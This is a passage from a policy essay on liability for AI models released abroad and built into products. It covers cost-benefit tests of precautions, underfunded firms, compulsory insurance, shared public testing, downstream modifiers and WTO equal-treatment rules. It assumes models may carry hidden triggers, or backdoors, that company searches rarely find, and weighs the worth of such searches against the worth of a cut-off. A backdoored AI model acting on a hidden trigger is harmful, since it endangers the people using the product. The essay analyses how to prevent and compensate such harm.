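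A later survey, Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), considers companies that must pay for the wrongs of people they can't monitor. He writes that the only remaining justification for this liability is to make the company bear the full cost of its business, so that it doesn't take on too much risky activity. An integrator's liability for faults in training has the same justification. It won't improve the training of a free foreign model, but it makes using a risky one more expensive.

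### What a check is worth

Suppose a check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of hazards, each of which has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*. If the company can fix whatever it finds at little extra cost, the check is worth making when

*d* × *p* × *H* > *c*.

In an invented example, the Dutch company sells 5,000 assistants. There is a 1 percent chance that a heating fault will cause €2 million of harm, so the expected harm is €20,000. The company considers three precautions, each costing €5,000.

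| Precaution | Share of the harm it prevents | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the model for hidden triggers | 5% | €1,000 |
| Testing a wide range of heating commands | 50% | €10,000 |
| Adding a cut-off, at €1 per home | 95% | €19,000 |

A €5,000 precaution has to prevent at least 25 percent of the harm to be worth its cost. The search for triggers prevents far less than that, while the cut-off easily meets the threshold. With the cut-off in place, only €1,000 of expected harm remains, so neither of the other precautions is worth €5,000 for heating alone, though the company would still need to test the locks.

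American lawyers call this comparison the *Hand formula*, after Judge Learned Hand, who used it to decide whether a defendant had been careless. Under the formula, the Dutch company is not careless if it skips the search for triggers, and a law that forced it to search would waste €4,000.

The same figures do not weaken the case for compensation. If the search were the company's only precaution, €19,000 of the expected harm would remain after it, and under a negligence rule residents would bear that loss. The law review article *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises the Hand formula for this reason. A company that need not pay for "reasonable" risks will also create too many of them. Suppose heating control earns the company €15,000 but causes €20,000 of expected harm, and no precaution is worth taking. The company will offer the feature under a negligence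 rule but leave it out under strict liability.

### Companies with less money than the harm they can cause

That calculation assumes the company can pay €2 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes a company with $30,000 that faces a liability of $100,000. The company treats the liability as if it were $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has, so it takes too little care and too many risks. It also has little reason to insure, since seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses it would never have to bear.

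If the Dutch company has only €200,000, its expected liability falls from €20,000 to €2,000. The cut-off would cost €5,000 and save it €1,900, so the company would have no financial reason to fit one under strict liability. Shavell also shows that a negligence rule can sometimes give a poor company a stronger incentive than strict liability. Under strict liability, the test of heating commands halves the chance of having to pay, so spending €5,000 on it is worthwhile only for a company with more than €1 million at stake. Under a negligence rule, if passing the test satisfied a court that the company had been careful, the company would escape liability altogether, and the test would be worthwhile for any company with more than €500,000 at stake.

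Shavell suggests extending liability to other parties that have money and can control whoever causes the harm. An integrator may well have money that a claimant can recover, but it can't control the developer. Making the integrator liable would therefore do more to compensate victims, another of Shavell's aims, than to prevent harm.

Compulsory insurance is another remedy. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that it tends to improve care if insurers can observe what their customers do, but can weaken it if they can't. In the Dutch example, a fair premium for full cover would be €20,000 without the cut-off and €1,000 with it, which gives even a poor company a strong reason to fit one. An insurer can easily check for a cut-off, but would find it much harder to judge whether the company's test commands were varied enough.

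### One model and a hundred testers

If 100 companies like the Dutch one use the same weights and the law makes each of them search for triggers, they will together spend €500,000 to prevent €100,000 of expected harm. If they all use the same tool, 99 of the searches add almost nothing. A single shared search would cost €5,000 and prevent the same €100,000 of harm, provided every company learned of the result and acted on it. A shared search is therefore worth its cost for any group of more than five such companies.

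Different kinds of tests would add more. If ten searches each had an independent 5 percent chance of finding the trigger, together they would have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But the extra searches help only if companies publish what they find, and a company that discovers a fault in its own product may prefer to fix it quietly.

Huang describes a related kind of waste that arises when gatekeepers compete. A bank that checks customers more strictly than its rivals can drive money launderers to them. The rivals then match its checks, and all the banks end up checking more than society needs. Some banks have left Caribbean countries to avoid the risk, which harms honest customers there. Integrators might similarly drop every foreign model, including safe ones. Where duplicated checking is the main problem, Huang prefers strict liability because it does not prescribe a particular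 check.

### Five rules compared

| Rule | Who bears the cost | What it does about a hidden trigger | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking documents | Importer, though the cost is small | Nothing, unless the developer knew of the trigger and disclosed it | EU legislators, in the AI Act |
| Duty to test | Each integrator | Rarely finds it, but finds many commoner faults | English courts, for toys and pencils |
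| Strict liability | Integrator, its insurer and, through prices, its customers | Compensates the victim and rewards general safeguards such as a cut-off | EU legislators, in the 2024 liability directive, and Bamberger and Guzman, for penalties |
| Local representative or bond | Developer | Nothing before the harm, but may make the developer easier to reach or provide some money | South Korea and the EU, for representatives |
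| Shared public testing with a safe harbour | Taxpayers, or all integrators through a levy | Has a better chance of finding it and warns every user at once | The two House committees back public evaluation of Chinese models |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative. A company must do so if it has no address or office in Korea and meets any one of several size thresholds, such as annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The representative deals with the government about safety measures and *high-impact* AI, the Act's category for uses that can seriously affect people's lives or rights. If the representative breaks these rules, the law treats the foreign company as having broken them. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative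 is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year on fines.

The Korean rule gives officials a representative to contact, but it does not require that representative to compensate injured people. A small laboratory whose weights Koreans download anonymously might fall below all of the rule's size thresholds. The EU's rule on representatives has no such revenue threshold, but it exempts many open-weight models.

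A bond would provide money as well as an address. In the United States, foreign companies without an American office can import goods in their own name if they post a customs bond and appoint an agent to accept legal papers, according to International Trade Insights (2026). The SAFE Act, a bill introduced in March 2026, would require every importer of record, the party responsible to customs, to have a real American presence. It would also require importers that use a continuous bond to have at least $100,000 of cover, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Non-Resident Importers Targeted by New Legislation* (2026) reports. However, customs bonds mainly secure duties and penalties owed to the government, and a downloaded model never passes through customs.

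A bond for injured people would need its own law. Even then, a €100,000 bond would cover only eight awards of €12,200, the amount the burned resident could claim. In 2008 Congress told GAO to study whether companies should have to prove that they could pay for a recall, for example with insurance or a bond. The tyre importer FTS had needed no such proof.

Shared testing makes better use of money than 100 separate searches, but companies also need an incentive to act on the results. A safe harbour could provide one. An integrator that registered its model, followed the published warnings and promptly reported new faults would be protected from fines and negligence claims over a hazard that the public tests had missed. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes a similar proposal for corporate gatekeepers, who would be immune from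 later legal action once they had made the required report, as long as they continued to act in good faith.

A safe harbour would also ease companies' fear that their own tests will become evidence against them. Another remedy, which Kraakman discusses, is to keep the results of voluntary audits out of court, as some environmental laws do. For AI models, a safe harbour should not remove the resident's strict liability claim, because the resident would then bear the loss from any danger the public laboratory had missed.

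Public testing also has limits. The laboratory tests the model rather than the assistant built on it, so it would not notice that a particular heater has no cut-off. Its results may not apply to a fine-tuned copy of the model. A published pass could also make integrators careless, much as the passed tests for heparin and wheat gluten reassured buyers.

### Companies that modify models

Some proposals would regulate only integrators that change a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another organisation's model. There are thousands of these developers. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. If each of the 18,000 ran a €5,000 test, the total cost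 would be €90 million.

They look beyond the original developer because small changes can undo its work. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and fine-tuning to improve performance typically uses less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, far below the EU's one-third threshold.

Williams and colleagues still advise against regulating every downstream developer. They recommend that governments begin with voluntary guidance, and that any rules for the original developers require them to reduce the risks of later modification. They would place duties directly on downstream developers only if a modification raises the risk to an unacceptable level and regulating the company that made the modification would meaningfully reduce that risk. Those duties could include testing for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

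This order makes sense for a rented model, whose developer can restrict fine-tuning and watch for misuse. It works less well for weights released for free by a developer that ignores foreign regulators, because the company that modifies them may be the only one a government can reach. The proposal also leaves out companies that use a model unchanged. The Dutch company might still count as a downstream developer, since the definition includes *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools such as a heating controller.

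### Free models, small firms and insurers

Liability could discourage developers from releasing open weights. A developer that has to appoint a representative or post a bond in every country may exclude some countries in its licence, as Tencent has done with the EU. Rules for integrators are less likely to have this effect because they place no duties on the developer. They may still reduce the use of free models, since some companies will instead pay for a model whose developer promises to cover their losses. That would hinder open development, but without such rules, companies would use free models while injured people bore the losses.

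Small firms have a stronger complaint about compulsory testing. A €5,000 test costs €1 per customer for a company with 5,000 customers and €100 per customer for one with 50. Shavell (2005) raises a similar objection to requiring full insurance or a minimum level of assets. These requirements can exclude firms whose work is worth more than the harm they are likely to cause. He concludes that the best minimum asset requirement may be well below the full harm a firm could cause.

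But a general exemption for small companies would be a mistake. Bamberger and Guzman warn that a large importer could split itself into many small companies with few assets, and an exemption would give it another reason to do so. A burn is also just as painful when a small company sold the assistant. Shared testing would help small companies most, and a cut-off costs every company about the same per device.

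Strict liability also depends on companies being able to buy insurance. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. An integrator whose insurer adopts such an exclusion may have to pay for a burn from its own funds. It then has the limited incentives that Shavell describes, and the resident may recover only part of the loss.

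Making insurance compulsory will not help if nobody sells it. A legislature could forbid the exclusion for bodily injury, but insurers might then refuse to cover AI products at all. Shavell mentions public funds for victims as an alternative, and an industry levy could finance such a fund. Insurance brokers have supported compulsory cover in the past, though they would have sold the policies. ProgramBusiness' *Bill Introduced to Show Product Recall Coverage* quotes the head of their American trade association praising a bill that would have required importers to show that they had liability and recall cover.

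### Foreign origin and equal treatment

A model's country of origin is weak evidence of whether it is safe, because a domestic developer can also overlook a hidden behaviour. Origin matters much more after an accident, when it affects whether a claimant can sue the developer and collect the money. Rules on representatives and compensation can therefore reasonably depend on origin, but it is a poor basis for deciding which models companies should test.

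Trade law supports the same conclusion. Article III:4 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods, forbids countries to treat imports less favourably than similar domestic products. Bamberger and Guzman accept that their proposal would probably breach it. Under their proposal, a foreign factory that copied every American safety procedure would still pay a higher penalty than an American one if a dangerous product got past those procedures.

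Bamberger and Guzman would defend the higher penalties under Article XX(d) of the GATT, which permits measures necessary to enforce lawful rules, such as those on product safety. WTO judges weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, and how far the measure restricts trade. The country must also avoid arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism. Bamberger and Guzman think the penalties would pass if no less restrictive measure worked and the penalties did not exceed the harm. This reading is probably optimistic, because they are defending their own proposal.

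They defend harsher treatment of imports only when domestic producers already face process rules that a country can't enforce abroad. They see no case for it if the law judges domestic products only by their results. A government that let domestic companies release models without testing them for triggers could not easily justify requiring the test for foreign ones. A rule aimed only at Chinese models would face a further objection, because the GATT also forbids favouring one foreign country's goods over another's. Governments can invoke a separate national security exception, but it fits household heaters less well than military systems.

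Even rules about representatives can be suspected of protectionism. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, argued that an earlier version of the 2013 bill on foreign manufacturers might be more about restricting trade than protecting the public. The EU's importer liability is easier to defend, because it gives people injured by foreign products roughly the same claim as people injured by European ones. American innocent-seller laws could be more open to challenge if they protect shops that sell domestic goods but leave shops that sell foreign goods liable.

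The GATT clearly covers a home assistant that arrives in a box. WTO members have argued since the 1990s about whether a download is a good or a service. The equal-treatment rule applies automatically to goods. For services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services requires a country to treat foreign suppliers equally only in the sectors it has listed, subject to any conditions it set there. A model that runs on the developer's servers is much more clearly a service than a download is.

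Many countries listed computer services in their WTO commitments in the 1990s, before anyone sold access to a language model, but those commitments may still cover AI. In a 2009 dispute over music and films, the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings extended to downloads. Some newer agreements avoid the classification problem. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each country from discriminating against the others' "digital products", including computer programs, but only those produced for commercial sale or distribution. To benefit, a developer that gives its weights away would have to show that its release was commercial, the opposite of what it would argue to escape liability under the EU's directive.
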